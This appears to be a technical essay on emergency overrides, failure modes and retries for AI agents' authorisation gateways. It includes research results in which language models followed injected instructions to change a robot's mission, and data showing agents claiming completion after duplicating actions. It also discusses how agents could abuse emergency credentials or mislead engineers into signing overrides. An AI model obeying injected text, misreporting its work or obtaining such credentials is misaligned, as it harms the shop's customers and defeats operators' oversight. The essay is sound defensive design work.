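| Request after someone declares an emergency | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An on-call engineer gives a reason and restores yesterday's policy | Allow | All five conditions hold |
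| The same engineer raises the refund limit to $100,000 | Refuse | Outside the scope |
| The same engineer restores yesterday's policy three hours later | Refuse | The time limit has passed |
| A support agent tries to restore yesterday's policy | Refuse | An agent isn't an eligible person |

When the authorisation service that evaluates *N* is down, *N* has no value, so the gateway should treat it as false. It should check the other five conditions without the service, perhaps using a signed file that lists the eligible engineers and permitted actions. If only the authorisation service can evaluate the rule, the override won't work during an outage, when the engineer needs it.

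*D* can cover only the duties that are due before the engineer acts, such as giving a reason, and her agreement to those due afterwards, such as reporting what she did.

In Cedar, where a matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`, an emergency `permit` would let the engineer do things the policy had left out, but not things it forbids, unless the `forbid` rule contains an exception. This is useful because the shop could put an exception in the rule that freezes policy changes at weekends, but not in the rule that protects accounts under fraud investigation. Health care already treats such choices as ordinary policy-writing. In *Data Access Policies*, guidance from the health-records standards body HL7, an organisation's written policy includes the circumstances in which staff may break the glass.

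*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book, defines "break-glass" differently, as a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. The chapter recommends it for cases such as a bad update that wrongly refuses large numbers of people, when engineers have to get round the system to fix it. A complete bypass has no *S*, so the engineer can either restore the policy or raise the refund limit, and the shop has to rely on choosing the right people and watching what they do. A company may still need a bypass for failures that nobody foresaw, but it can use one less often if a separate component can check the scope during an outage.

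### An override that starts from evidence

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes an override for a doctor whose patient can't consent to the release of their health records. The doctor logs in, identifies the patient from a biometric reading and sends measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen from medical devices. The system works out which emergencies the measurements indicate, such as a lack of oxygen, and looks up the relevant categories of record. A separate authority then signs a token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time. The database releases only the episodes of care that match.

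In this design the measurements serve as *E* and determine *S*. The doctor can't declare an emergency by ticking a box or choose how much of the record to see. Muslim and Grégoire tested the design only in simulations with synthetic data, so there is no evidence of how it performs with a faulty sensor or in an emergency missing from its table.

The shop could require evidence in the same way, by accepting a declaration only when several independent monitors can't reach the authorisation service. This would stop an engineer from using the override to save time while the service is working, but not an attacker who can crash the service, because the monitors couldn't reach it then either. The shop should therefore also require a person's decision.

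### Research on overriding a refusal

Academic work on overrides predates AI agents by many years. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, pointed out that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. In his example, a user comes to work early to meet a deadline and can't print a project proposal because someone has changed the printer's configuration. The user could fix the configuration file but doesn't have permission to edit it, and the administrator can't be found.

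Povey calls an action *legitimate* if the system expressly allows it and *dangerous* if the system expressly disallows it. Editing the printer file is *questionable* because it may be reasonable but needs privileges the user doesn't normally have. Under his *optimistic* access control, the system grants questionable requests automatically and an administrator reviews them later. To make this tolerable, every such action needs a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state, and the log must hold enough information to reconstruct and reverse the original action. Povey built a prototype for the Solaris operating system, called tudo, that intercepts programs' requests to the system, logs them and can undo changes to files.

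The scheme assumes that users are generally trustworthy, that they seldom need questionable actions and that an administrator can repair the damage. These assumptions suit an engineer who restores a policy much better than they suit an agent, which can make thousands of calls before anyone reviews the first. Some of those calls, such as emails to customers, cannot be undone. Povey thought that financial systems should keep strict controls because of fraud, while organisations such as hospitals might do better to allow the access and repair any damage later. He expected most organisations to combine the two, with strict rules in general and a few closely monitored exceptions, which is already close to an override within deny by default.

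Rissanen, Firozabadi and Sergot (2004), in *Discretionary Overriding of Access Control in the Privilege Calculus*, let a user override a refusal but require appropriate managers to audit and approve the override. They added an algorithm that identifies those managers from the access policy, so the company doesn't have to maintain a separate list of approvers that goes out of date. During an outage, however, the algorithm only works if it can still read a copy of the policy.

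In role-based access control, which gives people permissions according to their jobs, the answer to a request is normally "grant" or "deny". Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009) added "BTG", for "break the glass". Users with the right to override get this answer instead of a refusal and can decide whether to go ahead, while everyone else is still denied. BTG is quicker than DEFER in *Faramesh*, which makes the action wait, but it puts more trust in the user. It would be a bad answer to give an agent, since one that has learned to push through obstacles will probably use the override every time.

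*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) builds break-glass rules into standard access control models and the architecture that enforces them, in enough detail for a company to specify precisely what each override permits. The shop's engineers could then test the emergency rules in advance alongside the normal ones. They could not test an informal arrangement, such as an administrator's password in an envelope, in the same way.

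People often ask for an override when the information needed to judge the request is missing, contradictory or unreliable. Marinovic's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Rumpole*, addresses this problem, which matters a great deal in outages. Rumpole detects these gaps and lets the policy respond, for example by attaching stricter duties or involving more people. If the shop's gateway couldn't confirm that the engineer was on call because the staff rota was offline, it could ask a second engineer to vouch for her. A two-valued rule would have to treat *P* as either true or false, and would probably lock her out. Marinovic also made it possible for a broken duty to trigger a response, so the system could act if the engineer never filed her report.

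Rumpole's response to missing information can also be too strict. A worse outage leaves more facts missing, so the override requires more duties and more people. The shop should cap these requirements, or the override will be hardest to use in the worst outages.

### What HIPAA and NIST ask for

The Security Rule, published in 2003 under HIPAA, the main US health-information law, requires health-care organisations to establish, and use as needed, "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". It doesn't require any particular override, so a hospital might comply with a BTG button, a backup copy on a separate machine or both. Marinovic tested Rumpole on the override provisions of a different part of the law, the Privacy Rule.

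Control AC-3(10) in Special Publication 800-53, the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for "an audited override of automated access control mechanisms". Each organisation defines the conditions and the roles. In the rule above, the conditions are *E*, the roles are *P* and the audit belongs to *D*. The organisation has to add its own scope and time limit. A company that let its on-call engineers override any refusal for as long as an outage lasted could probably claim to meet NIST's wording, but someone who stole one engineer's login could then do almost anything.

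### Who may invoke it

Barrett and colleagues would generally restrict an override to the engineers responsible for keeping the system running. For zero-trust networks, where being inside the company's network gives no special access, they would also restrict it to "panic rooms" with extra physical security. They admit the irony of relying on location in a system designed to distrust it. They also want close monitoring and regular tests.

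For the shop, that means the on-call engineers for the authorisation service. Nothing in the scope would help a support manager deal with a queue of angry customers. If the shop also wanted to pay urgent refunds by hand during an outage, it should write a separate scope for its payments staff, who can judge refunds better than engineers can. In a small company, the same engineer will often declare the emergency and use the override, so *E* adds little to *P* unless the declaration needs outside evidence or a second person.

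Agents shouldn't be allowed to invoke the emergency override. If they could, an agent could gain permissions by causing an outage, and it might cause one by accident by retrying refused calls. An agent can still read the logs, find the bad policy record and draft the command to restore the old version. An engineer then decides whether to run it, under her own name.

Google Cloud takes a more relaxed view of temporary privileges in its advice to customers. It suggests letting agents raise their own privileges when an automated task requires it, so that they don't hold powerful roles permanently. It also suggests letting agents approve requests in software pipelines by checking that a matching ticket exists. Letting agents raise their own privileges reduces standing access, but an attacker who hijacks such an agent can raise its privileges at any time. An approving agent is also a weak check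 if the requesting agent can open tickets. These suggestions are for routine automation. For emergencies, Google Cloud recommends letting "select emergency responders" act without waiting for approval, with the option of requiring them to give a reason.

### The Sovereign Execution Broker

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) separates agents from emergency access more strictly. Its system controls agents that change cloud infrastructure, for example by opening a firewall port. An admission service reviews each proposed change and signs a certificate for that exact change. The broker, an enforcement point, holds the permissions to make changes, and the agent never receives them. When the agent submits a certificate, the broker checks the signature, the expiry time, the current policy version and whether the target has changed since the review. If every check passes, the broker creates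 a short-lived credential and makes the change.

He and Yu's main security claim, Theorem 1, is that an untrusted agent can change a production system only if the change matches a valid, unexpired, unrevoked and unused certificate, the target hasn't drifted too far, and the system can enforce the certificate's limits. The broker refuses changes when it can't reach the service that reports revocations, so it also needs an emergency route. He and Yu let certified human operators sign an override under a separate policy. The broker verifies the signature, checks that the emergency policy allows the change, raises an alert and makes a permanent record.

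An operator's emergency change to a production system without a normal certificate doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what *agents* can do. Similarly, a bank can truthfully say that no customer can open the vault without a signed slip, even though the manager has a key. The proof by He and Yu assumes that emergency identities are outside the agents' path and share no credentials with them. An agent that tries to change the system directly still has no identity that the system accepts, and an agent that goes through the broker still needs a certificate.

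The assumption would be easy to break in practice. Suppose the engineer activates her emergency credential on a laptop where a coding agent can read her files and run commands. The agent now has an identity that production systems accept, so the proof no longer applies. An agent might also write a misleading incident report that persuades her to sign a harmful override. Under the theorem, the change would count as hers, but most people would say the agent had caused it. He and Yu also list malicious overrides among the things an administrator might attempt, and the theorem doesn't protect against those.

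The override also depends on the broker, which verifies the operator's signature, so it works when the revocation service is unreachable but not when the broker has crashed. He and Yu acknowledge that the broker is a single point of failure, because an outage blocks every change by an agent. The obvious fix is to let one emergency identity reach the production systems directly. Read literally, this violates their assumption that those systems accept changes only from the broker and the sessions it issues, but the proof requires only that production systems reject every identity an agent could obtain. The shop could therefore add the direct route and the theorem would still hold, provided that no agent could obtain the emergency identity.

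He and Yu tested a prototype against nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and it blocked all of them. When they cut off the revocation service, the prototype began refusing requests once its five-second cache expired. They simulated these faults in a test environment and report no test of the emergency override.

### Elevating a person or restarting the agents

An override lets the engineer get the authorisation service running again, but it doesn't help customers waiting for refunds in the meantime. She can't approve thousands of agents' calls herself, and if she tried, the repair would suffer.

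The shop could instead restart its agents under a narrower emergency policy, which the gateways already hold as a signed file. This policy might allow agents to look up orders and pay refunds of up to $50, with a limit of 20 refunds per agent. A hijacked agent could then pay out at most $1,000, if the gateways share a count of its refunds. Under the grant described earlier, of 40 refunds at $500, it could pay out $20,000. Customers owed more than $50 would have to wait.

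Elevation briefly gives a few people more permissions than they normally have, so it needs the override rule. If every permission in the emergency policy is also in the normal one, a restart only removes permissions and needs no exception to deny by default, though the engineer may need the override to order it. The restart also differs from failing stale, because someone has decided in advance which permissions are worth keeping without the service. Any list of revoked agents has to stay in force, or the restart would restore access to the agent that the shop had just cut off.

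Restarting has risks too. An agent that stopped halfway through a task may repeat a refund it has already paid. He and Yu deal with a similar problem by attaching an identifier to each change, so that after a crash the broker can check with the target system whether the change went through. They injected 25 crashes during or just after a change, and the recovery program recorded every outcome correctly and made no duplicates. If the broker can't check, it treats the certificate as used and the agent must apply again. A restart clears a malicious instruction from the agent's working memory, but only until the agent reopens the email that contained it.

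 The shop would probably want both, with the restart to keep ordinary work going and the elevated engineer to end the outage.

### The dispute over standing emergency accounts

Many companies implement an emergency override as a powerful account that is always active and a few people can use when something goes wrong. In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) argue that such accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to remedy, because an attacker who steals the login immediately gets all of the account's powers, even when there is no emergency.

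The paper's main example is a breach at Microsoft, which it attributes to an attacker's use of an account with "exactly this type of elevated access". But elsewhere it describes this as a test account, left over from an older system, that had gathered privileges over the years. The breach is a good reason to delete old accounts, but it provides little evidence about emergency ones. The other cases include cloud data that Toyota left open to the public and logins stolen from Snowflake's customers, and the paper doesn't connect either to an emergency account. It is also a white paper by people who work for or advise AlienGiraffe AI, and it promotes an architecture for temporary access to data.

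An emergency account that is always active can be misused at any time during the year's 8,760 hours. If the shop has four emergencies a year and activates the account for an hour each time, its powers are available for only four hours. An attacker who steals the login at any other time has to get someone to activate the account first.

Bistolfi and colleagues therefore propose emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request temporary ones. Several authorised people must approve each request. The system then activates the permissions for a short, fixed period, alerts the security team at once and withdraws the permissions automatically. In the override rule, this design makes *T* very short and adds the approvals to *D*.

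The usual reply is that the approvers may be unreachable. In Povey's 1999 example, the user could not reach the single administrator. A larger pool of approvers makes this problem much less likely. Suppose each of four people has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. If the rule requires two particular people, there is an 81% chance that both will answer in time. If any two of the four can approve, the chance of getting two answers in time rises to 99.6%.

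The approval tool is harder to fix. All four people may be awake and willing, but if they have to log in through the system that has failed, none of them can answer, so their chances of answering aren't independent. During Cloudflare's outage in June 2025, all three ways of logging in to its customer dashboard were broken, so a customer whose approvers worked through that dashboard couldn't have got an approval, however many approvers it had. The component that activates the permissions can fail in the same way. Bistolfi and colleagues don't explain how their process would work in such an outage, so a company that adopts it needs a separate route for approvals as well.

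### Google's second person

Google applies much of this alternative to its own staff. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024), nobody may access the company's foundational services, such as its critical identity systems, without another authorised person's approval, even in an emergency. Engineers request temporary membership of powerful roles, typically for less than a day, and must cite an ongoing production emergency for sufficiently sensitive services. A security team then checks every grant of access to a foundational service.

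Requiring a second person's approval protects the shop from a single stolen login and from an engineer who mistypes a command at 3 a.m. But Barrett and colleagues warn that approval can become a formality, since people find it hard to refuse a manager or senior colleague standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and they see little value in the system if nobody feels able to say no. They also note that the approvers may all use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. For very risky actions, they would also require confirmation from the requester's phone.

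A narrow emergency scope makes the second person more useful because she can check a specific request, such as "Restore policy version 41", in a minute, even under pressure. A request for "Administrator access for one hour" gives her almost no information about what will happen during that hour. A narrow scope also limits the damage if she approves the wrong thing.

Google makes one exception to its rule. If its engineers are locked out of their own systems, one person may open a command line on a production machine alone. Google generates the keys for this through a separate process that it can audit, stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a full transcript of every session. Google therefore largely accepts the point that approvers may be unreachable, since even with its staff and resources it doesn't rely on a second person being available in every emergency.

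Such a key is technically standing access, since it would work at any time. It is still much safer than the always-active account that Bistolfi and colleagues object to, because an attacker can't steal it over the internet. Its main weakness is that it opens a command line with very broad powers, and Barrett and colleagues caution that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. The shop could avoid some of that risk by limiting its own offline key to restoring an earlier signed policy. The engineer could then bring the authorisation service back without help, but would need a colleague's approval for anything further.

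## Whether refusing or allowing does more harm

An emergency override lets a few people take a few actions. The gateway's failure setting determines whether every other request during an outage is allowed or refused. A company can choose that setting by comparing the harm of wrongly refusing a request with the harm of wrongly allowing one.

### The break-even point

Let *q* be the share of requests that would do harm if they went through unchecked, *L* the average loss from each of those, and *v* the cost of blocking one legitimate request. Over *N* requests, a gateway that allows everything costs the company *NqL*, and one that refuses everything costs it *N*(1 − *q*)*v*. Allowing is cheaper only if

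$$qL < (1-q)v, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{q}{1-q} < \frac{v}{L}$$

The figures in these two examples are invented. One agent pays suppliers. Blocking a legitimate payment costs $2 in staff time, and a harmful payment loses $10,000. The ratio *v*/*L* is 0.0002, so allowing is cheaper only if fewer than about 1 payment in 5,000 is harmful. Another agent looks up delivery dates. Blocking a lookup also costs $2, but showing a date to the wrong person does only $1 of harm. The ratio is 2, so allowing is cheaper unless at least two in three lookups are harmful, which is hard to imagine in an ordinary shop.

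The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a single failure setting for all calls will usually be wrong for one of them. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a design with a single setting. It puts the check in the core of the operating system, where a language model rates how dangerous each tool call is. If the rating engine is unavailable, the system denies every call until the engine recovers, including lookups of delivery dates. When the engine is working, the system blocks a call only if the model is more than 90% confident that the call is dangerous. Between 70% and 90%, it allows the call and logs a warning. An outage therefore blocks harmless calls in a system that normally allows calls the model is 85% sure are dangerous.

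### What changes the answer

Suppose 10,000 supplier payments arrive during an outage and one of them is harmful. Allowing them all loses $10,000, while refusing them all costs $19,998, so allowing is cheaper. Now suppose an attacker crashed the service to get one more harmful payment through. Allowing them all then loses $20,000, which makes refusing cheaper by $2. An attacker who gets a payment through also has a strong reason to crash the service again, so the shop would have more outages.

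The comparison for lookups is much less sensitive to added harmful requests. With 10,000 legitimate lookups, an attacker would have to add 20,000 harmful ones before refusing did less harm than allowing. But the figure of $1 per harmful lookup assumes that each does the same harm however many others there are. If those 20,000 answers together make a list of the shop's customers and when their parcels arrive, the list may be worth far more than $20,000 to a thief. A limit on the number of lookups per agent, which the gateway can enforce by itself, keeps the assumption roughly true.

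*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) measured security and availability under attack. When an attacker used forgery, 18.4% of attempts got past a system that failed open and 1.3% got past one that failed closed. Failing closed reduced availability by 8.2%, while failing open did not reduce it. If that 8.2% means legitimate requests refused, failing closed stops about 17 more forgeries in every 100 and blocks about 8 more legitimate requests in every 100. With the payment figures above, failing closed then does less harm than failing open if there is at least one forgery for every 10,000 or so legitimate payments. With the lookup figures, it does less harm only if there is at least about one forgery for every legitimate lookup.

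The same experiment included an attack by omission, which succeeded in 7.7% of attempts whether the system failed open or closed. Failing closed reduced availability by 11.5% but gave no extra protection against this attack, probably because the system never detected those attempts and so didn't apply its failure rule to them. Before choosing to fail closed, a company should find out which attacks its refusals would stop.

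*L* also depends on how much of a loss the company can recover. If the bank recovers 95% of the money from wrong payments, the average loss falls from $10,000 to $500, and the threshold moves from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 250. The company can't recover any of the loss when an agent emails customer records to a stranger.

Averages are a poor guide when a run of losses could ruin the company. In the earlier example of an outage with 10,000 payments, suppose an average of one payment per outage is harmful and the shop has $50,000 in the bank. Allowing is still cheaper on average. But if harmful payments occur independently, about one outage in 270 will contain five or more, which would empty the account. Refusing costs close to $20,000 every time. A small shop might sensibly refuse despite the higher average cost, for the same reason people insure their houses.

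Refusals can also do permanent harm, for example if the blocked payment was for a hospital's medicines. Even for ordinary payments, *v* rises as the outage goes on, because a supplier won't notice a payment that is an hour late but may stop delivering if it is a week late. Refusing can therefore be the better choice in the first hour and the worse one by the second day. A person should decide when to switch, because if the gateway opened automatically after an hour, an attacker could open it by keeping the service down for that long. Restarting the agents under a narrower emergency policy is better than allowing everything.

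Often nobody knows *q*. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 payment in 5,000 is harmful, the shop would have to review about 15,000 randomly chosen payments and find no harmful ones. For the lookups, reviewing three is enough, because if two in three were harmful, the chance that three random ones would all be harmless is 1 in 27. So uncertainty about *q* is a strong reason to refuse when the threshold is tiny, and hardly matters when it is large. Even 15,000 harmless payments would only show the rate on normal days, though, and *q* may be higher on a day an attacker chooses.

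### A failure rule for each kind of action

The telemetry system above sorts operations by risk. Operations on Europeans' personal data, 18% of the total, fail closed. Another 35% trigger a redirection, and the remaining 47% go ahead with an alert. When the researchers removed the middle options and left only "allow" and "deny", the share of false alarms rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because the system had to deny borderline cases. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) also describes a middle option. Its authorisation layer may not let an agent immediately carry out an action that is high-risk, that it has low confidence in, or whose effects it can't bound. If the action fits the user's request, it can still become a draft or wait for confirmation.

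Failing stale also changes the calculation, because the gateway still applies the last valid policy, which blocks most harmful requests. If that policy catches 99 of every 100 harmful payments, allowing what it permits does less harm than refusing everything, even when nearly 1 request in 50 is harmful.

The table applies this reasoning to the shop.

| Kind of action | Example | If no decision arrives |
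|---|---|---|
| Low-value read | Look up a delivery date | Allow, up to a limit per agent |
| Sensitive or bulk read | Export customer addresses | Refuse |
| Change that is easy to undo | Tag a support ticket, draft a reply | Follow the last valid policy and log it for review |
| Small payment | Refund $40 | Follow the last valid policy or a grant, up to a total per agent, then queue |
| Large or irreversible action | Pay a supplier $10,000, email every customer | Refuse for now and queue for new authorisation |
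| Change to permissions | Raise the refund limit | Refuse, and leave it to the emergency override |
| Action that limits damage | Stop a robot, cancel a payment run | Allow from a short list prepared in advance |
| Closing step of a transaction | Mark a refunded order as refunded | Allow under the authorisation for the first step |

The small payment gets a milder rule than the large one because the threshold is about 1 in 21 for a $40 loss and 1 in 5,000 for a $10,000 loss. Changes to permissions get a strict rule because one wrong change can let through any number of wrong payments, so no single value of *L* covers it.

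The last two rows don't follow from the calculation as it stands. Setting *v* at $2 means counting a refusal as a small nuisance with no other consequences, which is wrong when harm is already under way or the agent is partway through a job.

### When stopping isn't safe

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes an authorisation service for robots whose plans come from a language model. An operator signs a *mission*, which lists the actions, objects and places the robot may use and when the permission expires. An authorisation gate compares each proposed action with the mission, and a separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if both gates accept. For example, if someone tapes up a sign that redirects a hospital robot from Station 101 to Station 103, the language model may plan a trip to Station 103. Even if that trip is safe, the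 authorisation gate refuses it because the operator signed for Station 101.

The gate fails closed for mission actions. It rejects them when information about the robot's surroundings is stale, the mission registry has an error or the policy checker crashes. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that the robot's controller must not fall back on the model's raw commands when the gate crashes, and they want the gate to be a mandatory step on the way to the motors.

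But a robot that can't take any action may be left pressing an arm against somebody. Chepuri and Srivastava separate progress on the mission from emergency safety. They propose that a small set of actions "may be pre-authorized", such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. These actions belong to a separate policy, with narrow conditions on when each applies. The conditions are necessary because stopping, releasing force and returning to a safe position can each be the wrong response in some situations. For example, releasing force helps a person the arm is pressing on, but if the arm is holding a heavy box above them, the box could fall on them.

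All of this failure policy is a proposal. The paper reports tests of a working gate, but none with the gate down and none of the emergency actions. The gate passed 16 unit tests, blocked 11 unauthorised actions that Chepuri and Srivastava had written by hand, and accepted seven legitimate ones. They then ran 240 trials with an injected instruction meant to change the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in 23 of 120 trials and the open model Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. No test used a robot, and testing in a simulator is future work.

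In an early trial, the gate wrongly let the robot return to base. The mission was supposed to permit this only when a trusted sensor showed a low battery, but nobody had written that condition into the policy. The gate rejected the same action once the condition was added. Returning to a safe position is also in the emergency set of actions to permit in advance, so a similar omission there would let an attacker send the robot home whenever the gate was down. Attackers may well want to do this, since Chepuri and Srivastava list false emergency messages that keep a robot stopped among the attacks they worry about.

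The emergency list, like the shop's override rule, has to work when the gate has crashed, so the list and the sensors it relies on must be in a separate controller.

Refusing every change can do harm in the shop too, as it does when a robot arm won't let go. Suppose an agent lists a $900 laptop for $9 by mistake and the authorisation service then crashes. If the gateway refuses every change, the shop keeps selling laptops at a loss of $891 each. The shop's list of permitted safety actions should therefore include taking a listing offline. A hijacked agent could abuse that permission to take down every listing, so there should be a cap, perhaps ten listings per agent per hour, and putting a listing back online should need normal authorisation. Because allowing a safety action can also do harm, *q*, *L* and *v* apply to it as they do to a payment.

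### A refusal between two steps

A refund has at least two steps: paying the customer and marking the order as refunded. If the authorisation service crashes between them, a gateway that fails closed blocks the second step. The customer has the money, but the order still looks unrefunded, so another agent that receives the customer's earlier email may pay again. If one blocked update in 20 leads to a duplicate $500 refund, each refusal costs an average of $25, far more than $2.

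The shop can reduce the risk by having the agent mark the order "refund pending" before it pays and "refunded" afterwards. If the authorisation service crashes before the payment, the customer waits. If it crashes just after the payment, the "pending" mark warns other agents not to pay again. Alternatively, the service can approve the whole refund at once and sign a short grant that covers every step, so the gateway can let the agent finish without asking the service again. The grant should name the order and the amount, or an agent could use the closing step to make other changes.

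Some jobs can't be arranged that way, so the shop needs a prepared way to undo the first step. Undoing a step may not reverse all its effects. An agent can cancel a delivery that hasn't left the warehouse, but refunding the second of two duplicate charges still leaves the customer with both charges on a bank statement and perhaps an overdraft fee.

### Retries that repeat the action

If the gateway refuses a request before forwarding it, the payment didn't happen, and the agent can safely try again later. If the gateway forwards the request and the payment system doesn't answer, the payment may or may not have gone through. The agent needs to know which of these occurred. Google's agent gateway returns a generic 500 error by default when its authorisation call fails, and an agent could easily mistake this for a 500 from the payment system. A separate error that means "refused, not sent" would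 let the agent distinguish the two cases.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied what agents do when they can't tell whether an action took effect. Li built a test environment called LIMBO with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. LIMBO injects faults at chosen moments and keeps a hidden record of every action that took effect. Li tested nine models over 25,930 episodes in total.

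The results depended on what had gone wrong. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the best models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the request was still on its way, the best models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the first one arrived.

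Li proves that checking can't solve this problem. Suppose a refund request times out. It may be lost, or it may be stuck in a queue and go through in ten minutes. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout and then a list of refunds without this one on it. If the request is lost, the agent must eventually resend it to finish the job. If the agent resends at the same point while the first request is still queued, the customer gets two refunds. Waiting works only if the payment system guarantees a maximum time that a request can stay in transit, and Li notes that few services document such a limit.

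The standard solution is a request identifier, usually called an *idempotency key*. The sender attaches a unique label, such as "refund 1 for order 7431", to the request and to every retry. The payment system stores the label with the result. If the same label arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of paying again. The stuck request carries the same label, so it has no effect if the retry arrived first. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the gain as a move from "at-least-once" to "exactly-once" execution.

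When every action in LIMBO accepted such a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. With no other change to the system, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried.

Changing the key defeats its purpose, and some models do it because of how the prompt labels another key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a valid key and a second, unnecessary one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the other one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. A company that doesn't want key reuse to depend on the model or the prompt's wording should have the gateway create and attach the key.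 In LIMBO, software that attached keys automatically brought the share of tasks done exactly once to 99%, provided that every action accepted them.

The key has to identify the intended refund, not each attempt to issue it. If the gateway makes a new key for every call, the payment system treats each retry as a new refund. If the gateway uses only the order number, a customer who returns two items from one order gets only one refund. The payment system has to keep keys for longer than the outage. If it deletes them after 24 hours and the agent resumes after 25, the key won't prevent a duplicate refund.

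The shop can't rely on agents to report their own duplicates. In 90% of the LIMBO episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### A day without Microsoft 365

Most of the outages discussed so far lasted a few hours, but on November 12, 2026, Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook email and Teams, failed for almost a full day. International Business Times' *Microsoft 365 Down Again?* gives the times in Microsoft's preliminary report as 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next. The outage is relevant here because so much work stopped halfway, although it did not begin with an authorisation service and AI agents did not cause it. Microsoft called it "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement reproduced in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

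ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports an explanation from Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president. A fix that Microsoft installed on its network gateways in July had a hidden fault that made servers freeze under certain loads. Load tests missed the fault because they mostly used machines with fewer processor cores, where it was milder. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams had trouble and switched, as designed, from another gateway system to the one that serves email. Nearly 14% of the email system's gateway capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. The extra load triggered the fault, and traffic from each frozen server moved to the others. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

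Some AI tools lost access to their users' mail and files. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported trouble with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft 365, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026).

Email survived better than most work because mail servers can hold messages and deliver them later. *What to know about Microsoft's outage and why it takes so long* (Jacobson, 2026) explains that when a mail server can't reach its destination, it queues the message and tries again, usually without showing the sender an error. Queued messages eventually expire and bounce back, so Microsoft extended its time limit for incoming mail to 48 hours, as International Business Times' *Microsoft Outlook Down?* reports. The drawback is that all of the waiting mail arrives as soon as the servers recover. Jacobson contrasts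 this with login services, which turn people away during an outage and so have less of a backlog afterwards. That contrast would probably not hold for agents, since they can keep retrying after being refused.

Customers then had to work out what had been done. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and some applications closed through the weekend, even though Microsoft was restoring service. According to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, the council brought them back one at a time after checks, and all were running by Monday afternoon. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for both days because lawyers couldn't reliably receive the emailed codes they need to file documents.

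The same article gives an invented example in which a hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. An employee phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a truck, while the agent's record still reads "awaiting confirmation". If the agent retries when the connection returns, the hospital may get two shipments. If the hospital stops every agent until someone has checked everything, other urgent orders wait. PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) also warns against restarting automated work without checking its status. Neither article reports that an agent made such a mistake in November.

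### Restarting the queue

When no decision arrives, the shop's gateway could refuse the action but save the request with its key and an expiry time, much as email servers hold undelivered messages. *Faramesh* calls this DEFER. The agent would then have no reason to keep retrying, and could tell the customer that the refund is waiting and move on.

Queued actions should have expiry times, because otherwise the queue would carry them out even when they had become useless or harmful. The expiry time should depend on the action. A refund is still welcome after three days, but a reply to "Is the shop open this afternoon?" is useless by evening, and an order to buy shares may be harmful after a minute.

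Short expiry times also keep the backlog manageable. If normal traffic uses 80% of the authorisation service's capacity, 20% is left for old requests, so the backlog from a one-hour outage takes four hours to clear. After an outage as long as Microsoft's, it would take four days. The shop should release old requests slowly, starting with the most urgent, because the restored service could otherwise fail again under the load.

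If a request had already reached the payment system, then before releasing it the gateway should check whether the action happened. It can search the payment system's records for the key. For the hospital's order, the evidence might be an employee's note of a phone call, so the queue needs a place for staff to record what they learn. The gateway can skip this check for a request it never forwarded, unless someone has since dealt with it by hand.

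The request then needs a new authorisation, even if the service approved it before the crash. During a day's outage, someone may have revoked the agent's access, or the customer may have phoned and received the refund from an employee. The key wouldn't prevent a second refund if the employee used a different one. A manager's approval can also go out of date, for instance if the price of the supplies she agreed to buy has since doubled. Eurasia Review suggests letting agents read records and prepare drafts but not spend money. This would give the shop time to work through the queue before it lets them pay again.

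Requiring new authorisation causes trouble when only the last step of a task remains. Suppose agent 12 paid a refund before the crash, and the shop has since revoked its access because someone hijacked it. The service rightly refuses to let agent 12 mark the order as refunded, but the order still has to be marked or another agent may refund it again. The shop should hand such steps to a member of staff or a separate clean-up program with its own narrow permission, which can compare the order with the payment record and correct it. This check matters because a hijacked agent's account of what it has paid may be false.

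## Whether the emergency route works during the outage

An engineer who uses an override needs a login, a network connection and a component that can check her request. If any of these depends on the system that has failed, the override fails too.

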